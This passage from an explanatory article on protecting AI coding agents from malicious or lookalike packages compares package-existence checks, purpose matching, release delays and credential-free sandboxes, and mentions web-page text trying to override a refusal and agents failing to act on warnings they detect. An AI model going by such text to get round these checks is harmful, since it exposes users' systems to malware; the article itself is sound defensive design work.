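A trusted-publishing configuration created since 2 October expires unless the maintainer uses it within 48 hours, and the first use ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub also stopped npm from accepting releases from processes triggered by a comment, the route used in the August attack. For configurations created after 3 September, npm defaults to staged publishing, in which a maintainer has to approve a release before it becomes available. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan.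 An attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account might still be able to approve one.

### Fixed rules, judgement and interruptions

The checks cover different problems, so a strong result on one can't make up for skipping another.

| Problem | Does the package exist? | Do purpose and publisher match? | One-day delay | Sandbox without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabula in place of tabula-py | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Nothing to contain |
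| Lookalike published an hour ago | Misses it | Should catch it | Blocks it for a day | Limits the damage |
| Lookalike published last year | Misses it | Should catch it | Misses it | Limits the damage |
| Malicious release of the right package | Misses it | Misses it | Usually blocks it | Limits the damage |

Fixed rules are best for facts that a program can compare exactly, such as a domain, a hash or a publication date. They work even if the model misses the warning signs, and persuasive text on a web page can't override a refusal. But a rule can't easily detect that a package for plain-text tables is wrong for a PDF task. That check requires understanding the request, which a language model can do.

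A model that has doubts should therefore be able to stop an install that the rules allow, but it shouldn't be able to override a failed hash or a domain mismatch, however confident it is. The detection-action gap supports this, because a stop that the surrounding software enforces doesn't depend on the agent acting on what it detects.

Asking for approval too often creates a different risk, because people can start approving requests without reading them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. These are a security vendor's figures, but they give a sense of scale. A developer who had to approve all 350 would get about 17 requests per working day, and most people would soon stop reading them.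 If the agent asked about only 2% of the installs, the developer would get seven requests a month.

Because attacks are rare, most of those seven questions would probably still be false alarms, but that many specific questions is tolerable, especially if each comes with evidence and a safe alternative. Developers can reduce the number further by letting agents reinstall, without asking, versions that the project has already approved and recorded with a hash.

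Delays need the same kind of adjustment. A one-day wait on new releases doesn't hold up tabula-py, because version 2.10.0 has been out for a long time. For an urgent security fix, waiting a day may be more dangerous than accepting the small chance that the new release is malicious. The agent can show the user the published security notice and ask for an exemption for that version only, keeping the delay for everything else.
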